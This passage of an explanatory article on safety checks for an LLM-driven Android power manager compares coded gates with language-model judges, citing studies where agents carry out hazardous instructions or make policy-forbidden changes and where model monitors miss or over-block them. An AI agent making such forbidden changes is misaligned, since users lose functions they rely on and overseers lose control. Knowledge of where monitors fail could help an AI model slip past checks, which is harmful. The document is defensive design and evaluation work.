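Ranking the rules is more general. The checker first finds the values that satisfy the highest-ranked rule. Among those, it looks for values that also satisfy the next rule. If there are none, it picks the value that comes closest. With the map rule ranked first, the checker starts with 1600 to 4096 and chooses 1600, the value nearest to the battery limit. The driver can still read the map, and the screen uses less power than it did at 3000. With the battery rule ranked first, the checker would choose 512.

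Rules that protect functions should usually rank above rules that save power, but a fixed ranking doesn't account for how much is at stake on each side. A driver with 3% battery and 40 minutes to go might prefer a dim map to a phone that dies on the way. The ranking could change below a certain charge, or the phone could ask before the driver sets off, when answering is safe.

PowerLens ranks some of its instructions. User locks come first, then preferences learned for a particular context, then general preferences for an app. The rules are outside this order, so they can also conflict with user locks. If the driver turns the brightness back up by hand at 8% battery, PowerLens creates a user lock at 3000, while the low-battery rule still requires 512 or less. The planner then cannot follow both "ALWAYS respect user manual adjustments" and "NEVER violate CRITICAL constraints", which are both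 in its prompt. The user's choice should probably take priority, because the driver knows about the sunlight and can see the battery level.

Developers can find many of these conflicts before releasing a power manager. For each context, software can collect every lower and upper limit on a setting and check whether the highest lower limit exceeds the lowest upper limit. The software has to compare numbers, because the textbook logic is not enough to establish that 1600 is more than 512. It also has to check combinations of contexts, because low battery and navigation conflict here only when they occur together.

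### A fuller set of rules for navigation

Navigation relies on more than location mode. The illustrative set below uses settings that PowerLens can already change. It is not part of the published design, and its thresholds would need testing on each type of phone.

| What navigation needs | Condition after the plan | Does the published location rule protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning | Location mode is 3 | Yes |
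| Map data | Mobile data is on, or the phone has stored the map for the whole route | No |
| Screen | Brightness is at least 1600 by day or 400 at night, and the timeout is at least 10 minutes | No |
| Voice prompts | Media volume is at least 60 out of 160, and Bluetooth is on if it carries the sound | No |
| Processor | The speed policy is not "powersave", and at least four of the eight cores are on | No |
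| Running in the background | The limit on background processes is −1 or at least 2 | No |

Unlike the meeting rule, the map data rule requires mobile data to stay on even when the phone is connected to Wi-Fi. A driver may start navigation on home Wi-Fi. If the rule accepted either connection, the phone could turn mobile data off, and the driver would lose the connection once out of Wi-Fi range. PowerLens might not check again for up to five minutes.

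Two of the other rules show why rule writers need to know what each number means. PowerLens stores the active processor cores as eight binary digits, one for each core. The number 15 turns on four cores, but 128 turns on only one, so a rule of "at least 15" would allow a setting with one active core. The checker has to count the active cores instead. For the background limit, −1 is the phone's default and stands for Android's standard limit, while 0 allows no background processes. A rule of "at least 2" would therefore reject the default. This limit matters when a driver switches from the map to a message, which puts the navigation app in the background, although some apps are built to keep running even then.

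The checker can test the six rows separately, because a plan satisfies "A and B" exactly when it satisfies A and satisfies B. It can then report which need the plan would break, which helps the planner more than a general rejection. The checker has to test the alternatives within a row together, as with the two radios in the meeting.

Suppose a plan keeps location mode at 3 but turns off mobile data and Wi-Fi, sets brightness and media volume to 0, leaves only one processor core on and allows no background processes. At 45% battery, this plan passes both published hard rules. The phone could still locate the car exactly, but the driver would have an almost unreadable screen, no voice prompts and no new map data. The two rules are examples from a longer list that PowerLens loads from a file, and the full list probably blocks some of these changes. But anyone who copied only the published rules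 would leave five of the six needs unprotected.

The fuller set restricts nine of the 18 settings. The phone could still lower the refresh rate, pause syncing and turn off NFC. Alarm volume is also unrestricted, because navigation does not use it. But someone who depends on a glucose alarm needs to hear it as much during a drive as at any other time. Alarm volume should therefore have its own rule, which applies in every context and says that a plan must never leave the volume lower than the user set it.

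## How does the checker know what the user needs at this moment?

The navigation rule in PowerLens protects a driver only if the system detects that a navigation app is in use. Android can report exactly which app is on the screen, but the system relies on a language model's guess about what the user is doing in that app.

### Recognising the activity

The model bases its guess mainly on the interface tree, a structured list of the buttons, text and other elements on the screen, and on how long the user spent in each recent app. The phone's state can help too. For example, Feng and colleagues suggest that the name of the Wi-Fi network could show that the user is in a meeting room.

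They tested recognition on seven categories of app. The model identified the general activity in 83.0% of cases and the finer state within an app, such as whether the user was driving to a destination or only searching for one, in 78.8%. Music apps were the easiest at 93.2%, because their screens look distinctive. Content feeds were the hardest at 69.3%, because one scrolling list looks much like another.

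Labels were 83.0% accurate on average in the test, so 80 cycles a day would produce about 14 wrong labels if daily use matched the test. Most of them would probably do little harm. Confusing a feed with reading changes almost nothing, because the rules for both let PowerLens dim the screen heavily. Mislabeling a meeting as a video is worse, because the published rules set a minimum volume for meetings but not for videos. The average counts both kinds of mistake together, so it can't show how often a mistake removes the rule protecting a function the user needs.

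The model also returns a certainty score, which the published pseudocode never uses. When the score is low, a checker could apply the rules for every plausible activity. If the user might be in a meeting or watching a video, the phone would keep the refresh rate, the connection and the volume, and save a little less power.

### The app's name or the user's activity

The hard rule for navigation applies when the app is on a list of navigation apps, which ordinary code can check without error. The contextual rules, such as the one for meetings, depend on the model's guess about what the user is doing.

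The app's name is known exactly, but it is only a rough guide to what the user needs. Google Maps is a navigation app even when someone is reading restaurant reviews at home, so the rule will cause some false blocks. It also misses navigation in any app that is not on the list, such as a courier's work app with its own directions. A browser is even harder to classify, because it may be showing a video or a page of text, which need very different settings.

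However, a rule triggered by the app's name can apply sooner than one triggered by the label. PowerLens starts a cycle when the user switches apps, but not when the user starts doing something else in the same app. If someone chatting in WhatsApp presses the call button, the label may not change until the five-minute timer runs out, and the meeting rule would then not cover the start of the call. A driver who goes from searching to navigating in Google Maps does not have this problem, because the app's name has already triggered the rule.

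### A driver who opens a music app

The next case is an inference from the published design; Feng and colleagues do not report it. A driver is following directions in Google Maps and opens Spotify to change the album. Maps keeps giving voice prompts in the background.

Opening Spotify starts a new cycle, and the model correctly labels the activity as music. If only the app on the screen sets the context, the navigation rule does not apply, because Spotify is not a navigation app. Feng and colleagues describe music playback as needing almost no GPS, so turning location off is a reasonable choice for the planner, and neither published hard rule prevents it. Maps loses the car's position about 12 seconds after the driver opens Spotify.

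The mistake happens because the context can hold only one app and one activity, while the phone is doing two things. The label is correct, so more accurate recognition would not help. The planner might still avoid the mistake, since the app history shows that Maps was open a minute ago, but the driver would then be relying on the model's judgement, with no rule to catch an error.

Going back to Maps starts another cycle, which takes 12.2 seconds to restore location. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 340 metres in that time, and GPS may then take longer to find the car's position.

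A better context would list every function in use, and the checker would apply the rules for all of them. Here the context would list navigation and music, so the checker would keep location on.

### What Android can report about background apps

Android already keeps records that could fill such a list. Android Developers' *AppOpsManager* describes one that tracks when apps use protected functions, with separate entries for continually monitoring location and for doing so at relatively high power. Software can check whether a particular app is monitoring location now, or receive a notice whenever any app starts or stops doing so. The checker should therefore be able to detect that Maps is using location even when Spotify fills the screen.

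Ordinary apps can read only their own entries, because reading other apps' entries requires a special permission. PowerLens has root access, so it could probably read those too.

Continuous use of location does not reveal its purpose. A navigation app, a ride recorder and a family's location-sharing app may look the same. That is enough to justify keeping GPS on, but not to decide whether the user needs a bright screen and audible prompts. Three other signals can narrow it down:

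| Signal | What it can show | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground service type | An app is running a task of a declared type, such as "location" or "phoneCall" | "Location" covers both navigation and location sharing |
| Notification category | An app is showing a notification for turn-by-turn navigation, a call or an alarm | The app's programmer has to choose the right category |
| Satellite receiver status | GPS has started or stopped | It does not identify the app |

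A foreground service is work that an app continues while the user does something else. Since Android 14, apps have had to declare a type for each one, according to Android Developers. Ordinary apps lost the ability to list other apps' services in Android 8, according to the same source, so a checker also needs extra privileges to see them. Notifications are easier to access. Android Developers' *NotificationListenerService* describes how a program, with the user's consent, is notified whenever an app posts or removes one. Android Developers' *GnssStatus.Callback* describes callbacks for the satellite receiver's status.

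A checker could combine these signals. If an app monitors location and shows a navigation notification, the checker applies all the navigation rules. If the app only monitors location, the checker keeps GPS on and lets the planner dim the screen.

The signals show what apps are using, which is not always what the user needs. After PowerLens turns location off, the satellite receiver stops, so GPS appears unneeded at the next cycle. The checker should therefore record which apps were using a function before a plan disabled it.

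### Changes during the cycle

Even a correct context can be out of date by the time PowerLens acts on it. The user may start to navigate or answer a call during the 12.2-second delay after PowerLens reads the context. Across 80 cycles a day, these delays add up to about 16 minutes.

The user's needs can change between the check and the setting change, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends locking whatever the program is checking so that nothing can change it before use. A power manager can't do this because it can't stop the user from opening a map. *CWE-367* also suggests shortening the time between check and use, which reduces the problem without fixing it, and checking again after the action.

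Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much different checks help. They set up a database with 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and had a second program change the data just before a write. When the software checked the data once and did not recheck it before writing, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check.

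Three stricter methods let through no unsafe writes under the conditions the researchers had declared, but they differed in how often they stopped safe writes after a harmless change. Refusing to write if anything had changed stopped all of these safe writes, and refusing only if the relevant record had changed stopped 80%. Rechecking the needed conditions as part of the write stopped none.

PowerLens's published pipeline resembles the check that did not help. Discarding the plan whenever the user has switched apps would be safer, but it would throw out a good plan when someone moves from Instagram to a news app. It would also miss the WhatsApp call, where the app stays the same.

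Re-reading the context just before applying the plan deals with both cases. Ordinary code would look up the current app and the background signals, then test the rules again on the planned settings. If navigation has started, the code would drop the change to location and keep the lower refresh rate. This second check should take a fraction of a second because it does not call a language model. Rules that depend on an inferred activity are slower to retest, since inferring the activity again takes 1.9 seconds.

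A call could still begin in the very short gap between the second check and the setting change. A database can test a condition and write a value in one step, but the commands in the Instagram example only set a value. To cover this gap, the power manager could watch for the start of a call or navigation and restore the settings immediately, without waiting for a new plan.

Asking the model how sure it is would be a poor substitute for checking what the user needs now. Zheng and colleagues collected proposals from several small language models, and 87% of the proposals had confidence scores in the top tenth of the scale. Those scores were little better than chance at separating good proposals from bad ones. A larger model would have the same problem, because its confidence can't reflect changes that happened after it read the data.

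### Why user locks come late

If a harmful change gets through, the user can reverse it, and PowerLens then creates a user lock on that setting. It detects the reversal by state differencing, which compares settings at the start of each cycle. This doesn't require guessing the user's activity, so it works even when the activity label is wrong.

The lock protects the user only after something has gone wrong. The driver has to notice that the map has frozen, work out that location is off and turn it back on while driving. The lock then lasts for the current session in that app. The published design suggests that if the driver restores location in Maps and then returns to Spotify, the lock ends and location can be turned off again.

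Repeated corrections can turn into a lasting preference, but this takes time. Feng and colleagues give each possible preference a confidence score, which starts at 0.5 after the first correction. Each later one updates it, where d is the number of days since the last update:

new score = old score × 0.93<sup>d</sup> + 0.2

PowerLens adopts a preference once its score passes 0.8. Each repeated correction multiplies the old score by 0.93<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of days since the last correction, and adds 0.2. With daily corrections, the score rises from 0.5 on the first day to 0.665 on the second and 0.818 on the third. But for someone who drives only on Saturdays, d is 7 and 0.93<sup>7</sup> is about 0.60, so the new score is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.2 = 0.50. The score stays at about that level however many Saturdays the driver corrects the setting. By this formula, PowerLens never adopts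 a preference from corrections made four or more days apart.

PowerLens treats a session without corrections as a sign that the user is satisfied, and raises its confidence in the preferences it applied. In a 14-day study with ten people, the share of changes that users reversed fell from 25.7% on the first day to 4.9% on the last. For brightness and volume, the drop probably reflects real learning, because people can see or hear the result. But if PowerLens has turned off the Bluetooth link to a glucose sensor, the user may change nothing because no alert arrived. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect unwanted changes to settings whose effects are delayed or invisible.

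### Needs that no activity reveals

A glucose monitor runs mostly while its app is closed, so the user's screen doesn't show that it is running. It also fits none of the seven categories that Feng and colleagues tested (video, reading, navigation, meetings, social apps, music and content feeds). A checker that always recognized the user's activity correctly could still silence the alerts that the FDA warned about.

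Some of Android's records could show that such an app is present. While connected to its sensor, the app may run a foreground service of the type "connectedDevice", which Android Developers defines as interaction with external devices over Bluetooth and similar links. The "health" type sounds more suitable, but it is meant for fitness apps such as exercise trackers. A rule could keep Bluetooth on whenever any app runs a "connectedDevice" service. The same rule would keep a smartwatch connected, though this would use some battery.

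Battery exemptions are another clue. Software can check whether an app is on Android's list of exempt apps, according to Android Developers. Users can edit this list, so an exemption may mean that somebody wanted the app to keep running. But Google also accepts exemptions for apps that automate everyday tasks, and phone makers can exempt apps by default, so an exemption doesn't prove that an app is important. An exemption also doesn't show which settings the app needs. It lifts some of Android's own limits on the app, but it would not stop PowerLens from switching off Bluetooth or lowering the alarm volume.

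The checker can see only some scheduled alarms. Android Developers' *AlarmManager* documents a command that returns the next alarm clock any app has set. The command leaves out later alarms and every other type of alarm, so a reminder to take medicine may not appear. A glucose alert has no scheduled time because it depends on the user's blood sugar.

The next alarm can also show when the user needs more power saving. Android 12 and later versions let software request an estimate of how long the battery will last. If the alarm is set for 7:00 and the battery is likely to run out at 5:00, the power manager should save more power overnight but leave the alarm volume alone.

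The most dependable method is to ask the user for a list. Someone with a glucose monitor could select its app and mark what it needs, such as Bluetooth, a network connection, and the notification and alarm volumes. The checker would then protect those settings in every context. PowerLens already surveys the phone's settings when the user installs it. It could also survey the apps and suggest any that have a battery exemption or declare a "connectedDevice" service, so the user wouldn't have to remember them all. It would need to ask again whenever the user installed a new app of this kind. Many people won't know which radio their sensor uses, so the app's maker could supply that information.

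Other needs don't show up in any data on the phone. Someone waiting for a hospital to call tonight needs the ringtone to be loud enough to hear, and the power manager can't account for that unless the person says so.

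## Should ordinary code or a language model run the check?

Feng and colleagues say PowerLens provides "deterministic safety guarantees". A deterministic check always gives the same answer for the same plan, rules and phone state. PowerLens stores its rules in a file but copies them into a prompt, and a language model decides whether the plan complies. A program could evaluate the formulas exactly, but the published design has the model do this, including simple comparisons such as 1 with 3.

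The team compared eight models by having each run a full cycle on the same snapshot of an idle phone with a full battery, then scored the results out of 25. GPT-4o scored 24, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which PowerLens uses, scored 23. The team disqualified GPT-4o-mini, which scored 9, because it checked the plan against the wrong category of rule. All eight models had the same rules, so the protection depended on which model applied them. GPT-4o-mini is small and old, and current models should do better, but a single snapshot of an idle phone can't show how often the better models make the same mistake.

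### What changes if code runs the check

A program would apply the plan to a copy of the settings and test each condition on the result. It would choose the rules by looking up the open app in a table, so it would check a navigation app against the rules for video only if the table were wrong. The program would not read the planner's written reasons, so they could not affect its verdict.

Ordinary code would also be easier to test. The location rule has four possible values, and the low-battery rule has 4,097 brightness levels at each battery percentage. A programmer can test every case before release, and the program will give the same answers on the user's phone. A language model that passes a test may still answer differently when the prompt contains another app or a longer plan.

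Removing the model call would shorten the cycle from 12.2 seconds to about 9.8 and save about seven cents a day. A coded check is also quick enough to repeat just before the phone applies the plan.

Code might also stop some of the violations that PowerLens lets through. Feng and colleagues report a violation rate of 0.59% after the check, and attribute the remaining violations to combinations of settings that their rules do not cover. But they define a violation as a change that breaks a hard rule, and a program that evaluates that rule should catch it. Some of these violations may therefore occur because the model misapplied the rules.

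PowerLens already uses code to detect settings that the user has changed by hand, because code does this reliably and without extra overhead. The same reasons favor using code to compare a plan with a rule, though the code would depend on the model's label for the user's activity.

### Rules that a program can run

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules that a program enforces on an agent. Each rule has a trigger (the event that starts the check), a list of conditions, and an action to take if they are all true. The PowerLens navigation rule might look like this in their format:

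```
rule @keep_location_for_navigation
trigger
    apply_plan
check
    navigation_app_open
    location_after_plan_below(3)
enforce
    set_location(3)
end
```

Unlike the PowerLens formula, which describes what must be true, the conditions describe what has gone wrong. The enforcement step can also stop the action, ask the user, or ask a language model to reconsider. A power manager that runs 80 times a day should usually correct the value itself.

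Somebody has to write a short program to check each condition. For example, one AgentSpec rule stops a household robot from pouring water onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. Checking "navigation_app_open" would similarly need a list of navigation apps.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated household agent with ten kinds of hazard. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the kind of hazard. With them, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took milliseconds. The team had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so this result mainly confirms that code reliably applies rules for risks people have already identified.

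When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household agent instead, 96% of what the rules stopped was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. Translating ordinary language into formal rules can go much worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25 to 34% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The review rates most of the field's main findings as very uncertain, so newer tests may give quite different figures. For now, a model can draft rules for a power manager, but a person should check them.

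### VeriSafe Agent

The best evidence for a coded checker on phones comes from agents that tap buttons and fill in forms for the user. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, describe a system called VeriSafe Agent that checks what such an agent is about to do. Suppose the user asks for a table at restaurant R before 7 pm today. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the request into a rule, where ∧ means "and":

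restaurant = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ table available → reserve

When the agent tries to tap "Reserve", code inside the app reports what the tap would do before the app carries it out. A program then compares that effect with the rule. If the agent has chosen 8 pm, the program blocks the tap and tells the agent which condition failed.

The program enforces the complete rule only at critical steps, such as placing the order. At earlier steps, a failed condition produces only a warning, because the task may be unfinished. For example, someone buying three apples may add them to the basket one at a time, so the rule "apples = 3" is false until they add the last one.

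Lee and colleagues tested the system on 300 instructions across 18 apps. For 150 of them, a recorded sequence of taps carried out the instruction. For the other 150, the team altered the instruction so that the taps no longer matched it, for example by replacing "top-selling books" with "newly released books".

The checker was right in 94.3% of cases when it wrote its rules from scratch, and in 98.3% when it could draw on conditions that had worked before. In the better version, it wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct sequences (about 4 of 150) and missed 0.7% of the wrong ones (about 1 of 150). That version assumes the system already has suitable conditions stored for the instruction, so its results are probably optimistic for new requests.

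The team also tested two reviewers that used GPT-4o to judge the agent's actions directly. One judged each action before it happened, and on the 25 longest tasks it wrongly flagged 60% of the correct sequences. The other judged each action afterwards, from the resulting screen. It did about as well as VeriSafe Agent on short tasks but worse on long ones. Because it runs after the action, it also can't stop a payment or a message.

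A model that is called repeatedly has more chances to make an error. The long tasks averaged 19 steps. If a reviewer wrongly stops 5% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly stop 1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or 62%, of correct 19-step tasks. PowerLens runs about 80 checks a day, so a checker that erred on 1% of them, also independently, would make at least one error on 55% of days.

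VeriSafe Agent's feedback also helped the agent complete more tasks. Without feedback, the agent completed 10 of the 25 long tasks. It completed 13 of the 15 it had failed when it got feedback from the better version of VeriSafe Agent, but none of them with feedback from the model-based reviewers.

These comparisons used 2024 models, and stronger reviewers might close some of the gap. VeriSafe Agent also combines logic with model judgment. It uses a model that measures similarity of meaning to decide whether "Jan 01" and "January 1st" match, and it relies on the agent to identify the critical steps. App developers have to describe what their buttons do, though the researchers wrote these descriptions by hand for the test.

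The largest remaining weakness is that a language model writes the rules, and one wrong condition can block a whole task. VeriSafe Agent reduces this risk by having one model translate the rules back into ordinary language and another compare the result with the user's request. The risk is easier to reduce in a power manager because it uses the same rules every day, so people can write, test and correct them before anyone installs the software.

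### What code cannot read from a setting

A rule may depend on a condition that no setting records, such as "this screen shows active guidance". A route preview and a live route can both show a map, a destination and an arrival time. A program could search the interface tree for a button that ends the route, but the button's label may differ between apps and languages, and an update could change it. A language model can often recognise guidance in an app it has never seen, such as the courier's work app, which is not on any list, but it will sometimes be wrong.

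Code applies its rules exactly but misses faults they don't cover. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a coded checker with eight rules looked for six types of fault in records of agents' work. It caught every fault of four types and none of the other two types.

Even an exact condition can be only an approximation of what the user needs. For example, a program can check that brightness is at least 1600, but the driver needs to be able to read the map, which depends on the sunlight, the map's colours and the driver's eyesight. The program checks only a substitute for readability that somebody chose in advance.

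*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) calls it over-claiming to treat such a question as one that code can settle. Under-claiming is using a model to answer a question that a line of code could settle, as PowerLens does to check whether 1 is at least 3. Over-claiming is usually worse, because the system reports that it has checked something it never assessed.

Rhodes asked four models to sort rules into those that code can check and those that need judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, but on the rules of a working agent, all four wrongly said that code could settle 29 to 71% of the conditions that needed judgement. Rules for agents often look mechanical because they mention named fields, and so do rules about phone settings. PowerLens has few enough rules for a person to sort them once, before release.

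### What a gate can enforce

A gate is a program that inspects an action before it takes effect and then allows, blocks or replaces it. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce. Here, enforcing a rule means never letting a violation through and never interfering with behaviour that complies.

Ray proves that a gate with exact facts can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. "Never turn location off while a navigation app is open" is a safety property. "If Bluetooth goes off, it must eventually come back on" is not, because Bluetooth could always come back on later.

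The gate must also be able to represent the rule, which means storing and comparing whatever the rule refers to. For example, a limit of three brightness changes an hour needs a counter and a clock. A gate with exact facts can enforce any safety property it can represent.

The hard rule for navigation meets these requirements. Android reports which app is open, and a program can calculate what the location mode will be after the plan runs. A correct program will therefore never allow a plan that breaks the rule or block one that complies with it. It will still block a plan that turns off GPS while someone reads restaurant reviews at home, but only because the rule is too broad.

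When a rule depends on what the user is doing, the gate has only an estimate. Suppose a model reads the screen and gives a probability that the user is navigating. The gate then needs a threshold above which it protects navigation. A lower threshold leaves fewer navigating users unprotected but blocks more power-saving changes that would have been harmless.

Ray proves that nothing built on the same score can avoid this trade-off. A better model may get more out of the same screen, but the information on the screen limits every model. Adding information can improve the trade-off, so Android's record that an app is monitoring location may help more than asking a model to look at the screen again.

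Setting a model's threshold to miss few harmful instructions can make it block many harmless ones. Ray had 23 models score 132 instructions, of which 35 were harmful. One small model, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones when its threshold was set to keep misses below 10%. It blocked so many partly because there were so few harmful examples, which forces a cautious threshold. The same trade-off applies to phones, but these figures do not, because the task was about security.

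The best threshold depends on how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability that the user is navigating, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false block. Allowing a change that would disable navigation has an expected cost of pM, while blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The gate should block when

pM ≥ (1 − p)F, or equivalently p ≥ F / (M + F)

This is the simplest case of a formula in Ray's paper. It suggests a separate threshold for each setting. The cost ratios below are invented to show how this would work:

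| Setting that navigation needs | Cost of a miss compared with a false block | Protect it when the probability of navigation is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 49 times | 2% |
| Media volume for voice prompts | 9 times | 10% |
| Map brightness | 4 times | 20% |

If the model estimated a 5% chance that the user was navigating, the phone would keep GPS on but could still dim the screen. The method only works if the probabilities are accurate, so that when the model estimates 10%, the user is navigating about one time in ten. Developers would have to test this in real use, because a model's stated confidence is often unreliable.

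Ray also shows that testing a gate in isolation can mislead, because blocking an action can change what the agent proposes next. For example, a planner that can't turn off GPS might dim the screen further instead. Developers therefore need to test the checker both by itself and running within the whole power manager.

### Two tests with different results

Two 2026 studies tested gates on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer service agent and changes bookings or orders under a written policy. The benchmark's airline tools make some changes that the policy forbids and report no error. Phones have the same weakness, since a command from PowerLens can turn off location during a drive.

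In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four gates in ordinary code for the airline tasks. Each gate read the database and compared a proposed change with one part of the policy. The gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second, larger set of runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the team did not repeat that test. Blocking forbidden changes helped the agent succeed because a wrongly cancelled booking counts as a failed task.

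Nearly all of the gain came from the gate that checked whether a customer was entitled to cancel. It blocked 161 changes and was right every time. Another gate, which checked baggage allowances, was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks. Code applies a rule consistently even when the rule is bad, so developers have to measure each rule's false blocks separately. The team also wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the results may overstate how well the gates would work on new ones.

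Reddy and colleagues found no gain on a set of retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden changes. A power manager would likewise gain little from a rule that Android already enforces.

Im (2026) reported in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* that gates made no significant difference to how often agents made forbidden changes on the same benchmark. This need not be a contradiction, because Im's gates used a language model instead of code. GPT-4.1-mini decided whether to approve each change after reading a shortened record of the conversation.

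Some of the errors occurred because the record kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, a customer wanted to modify an order, which was allowed because the order was still pending. That status appeared at character 950, so it was missing from the model's prompt. The model rejected the change five times, and the episode ended with the order unchanged. The study shows how a model can block good changes when its prompt leaves out a fact. It is not evidence against coded gates, because code that looked up the status in the database would have found it.

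Im also had models judge completed conversations. In 11 of them, human reviewers had confirmed that the agent made a forbidden change. GPT-4.1-mini approved 10 or 11 of these, depending on the version of the test. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, approved six. When it also received the policy, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the reviewers considered fully correct. Ray describes this kind of trade-off.

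A simple check that used no language model caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only two of the 55 correct conversations. It compared whether a change had happened with whether the task called for one. It had the advantage of being given the expected answer for every task, which somebody had to specify. It also missed most cases where the agent made the wrong change when one was due. A phone checker that tested only whether location was on would similarly miss a switch to a mode without GPS.

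Code also has an advantage wherever it can read the facts directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) reports a test on 120 computer tasks in which a coded checker agreed with human reviewers on 113 and a model working from screenshots agreed on 95. Code can read a phone's settings directly, but not what the user is trying to do.

### How to divide the work

A power manager should use a model to interpret the situation and code to enforce the rules. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) describes a similar division for phone agents, in which code detects explicit changes to the system and a model judges the context. For PowerLens, it could look like this:

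| Job | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Write and test the rules | People, perhaps starting from a model's drafts |
| Read the settings, the open app and Android's records of background apps | Code |
| Estimate what the user is doing | Language model |
| Select the rules that apply | Code, using the records and the model's estimate |
| Propose a plan | Language model |
| Test the resulting settings and correct them | Code |
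| Write the commands | Code, from tested templates |

A model could also review the plan for harms that no rule covers, such as turning off Bluetooth while a glucose sensor is using it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a rejection by code should override a model's approval. The model could then only add to the changes that the code blocks. Some of these extra blocks would be mistaken, which is acceptable when they waste only a little battery power.

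Pairing code with a model makes more sense than pairing two models, because models tend to overlook the same cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that 7 of 560 dangerous actions got past both a set of coded rules and a model, while 29 got past both models in a pair with similar accuracy.

If a model still writes the commands, code should check those too. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that looks for invalid shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of them but also flagged 10% of the valid ones. A command that sets the brightness to 120 instead of 1200 would pass such a check because it is valid, so the program would also have to compare each command with the approved plan.

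When a checker rejects a plan, the model may fail to find a better one. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) describes a checker that intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often failed to revise their actions after it blocked them. A power manager can avoid most of this problem by correcting the rejected values in code and keeping the rest of the plan.

The checker also needs a safe response to its own faults. When a gate crashed in Reddy and colleagues' software, the software let the change through to avoid blocking good changes by accident. For a power manager, blocking the change is usually better. If the rule file is damaged or a reading is missing, the phone can skip the new power-saving changes. It can also restore the user's normal settings for functions that may already be off, such as location during a drive.

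Suppose someone is following walking directions in a travel app that isn't on the list of navigation apps. The model labels the activity as probably reading but assigns navigation a probability of 15%, and the planner proposes turning location off, lowering the volume and dimming the screen. With the thresholds above, the code keeps location on and the volume unchanged but lets the screen dim. The user can still hear the directions, although the map may be hard to read in the sun. If Android also reports that the app is showing a navigation notification, the code does not need the model's estimate and can keep the screen bright too.

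## What do rules miss even when they are applied correctly?

A checker can approve a harmful plan even when it has exact information about what the user is doing and evaluates every rule correctly. Its rules test settings, but a function needs more than the right settings to work. For example, navigation needs location to be on, but that alone isn't enough.

### How much does passing a check prove?

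*Can You Check That?* (Masood and Nofal, 2026) measured how often wrong answers pass a check of this kind. Its system, Touchstone, automates tasks for network operators. Seven small language models, which an operator can run on its own machines, propose answers. A short program tests the answers against a condition that every correct answer must meet, and Touchstone sends the doubtful cases to a larger model, GPT-5.5.

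Such a check guarantees only that every correct answer passes. An answer that fails must therefore be wrong, but one that passes may also be wrong. The false-accept rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

| Task | What the program tests | Errors of the best small model alone | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find contradictions in a list of network requirements | Does the list declare the same connection both possible and impossible? | 16.0% | 0.0% |
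| Translate requirements into a formal specification | Do all places and addresses come from the request, and is the number of rules about right? | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| Turn a line from an OpenSSH log into a template | Can the template reproduce the line? | 25.7% | 27.7% |
| The same for HDFS logs | The same | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| The same for Proxifier logs | The same | 35.0% | 30.0% |

The last two columns are nearly equal for the logs. The comparison is rough, because the accepted answers came from a vote among all seven models, but it suggests that passing this check means very little. A template replaces the variable parts of a line, such as names and addresses, with wildcards. A template with too many wildcards still reproduces the line, and a single wildcard would reproduce any line.

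The contradiction check is much stronger because a wrong answer of "no conflict" clashes with something the program can find in the request. In general, a check is stronger when fewer wrong answers meet its condition. Masood and Nofal had no check at all for multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, since a wrong option looks as well formed as the right one.

Despite the 0%, Touchstone got 1.4% of the contradiction problems wrong, while GPT-5.5 alone got all of them right. The errors probably came from small-model answers that the check could not settle, because it can prove that two requirements conflict but not that a whole list is consistent.

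The location rule in PowerLens rejects any plan that turns location off. But it is as poor as the log check at catching plans that mute the voice prompts or cut off map data, because those plans leave location on, just as good plans do.

The false-accept rate, which is the share of accepted plans that are harmful, also depends on the planner. Suppose 20 plans in 100 are harmful and the rules catch 15 of them. The checker accepts 85 plans, of which 5 (5.9%) are harmful. If a better planner makes only 4 harmful plans and the rules catch 3, the checker accepts 97, of which 1 (1.0%) is harmful. The rate changes even though the rules catch 75% of harmful plans in both cases, so developers need to measure it again whenever they change the model.

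### Needs that nobody listed

PowerLens allows any valid change that no rule forbids. For example, a commuter who pays at the ticket gate by phone might read the news on the way to the station, and the planner might turn off NFC because reading does not need it. None of the published rules mentions NFC, so the plan would pass, and the phone would not respond at the gate.

Turning off automatic syncing can cause a failure that is harder to notice. If a colleague moves a meeting from three o'clock to two, a phone that has stopped syncing its calendar may still show three.

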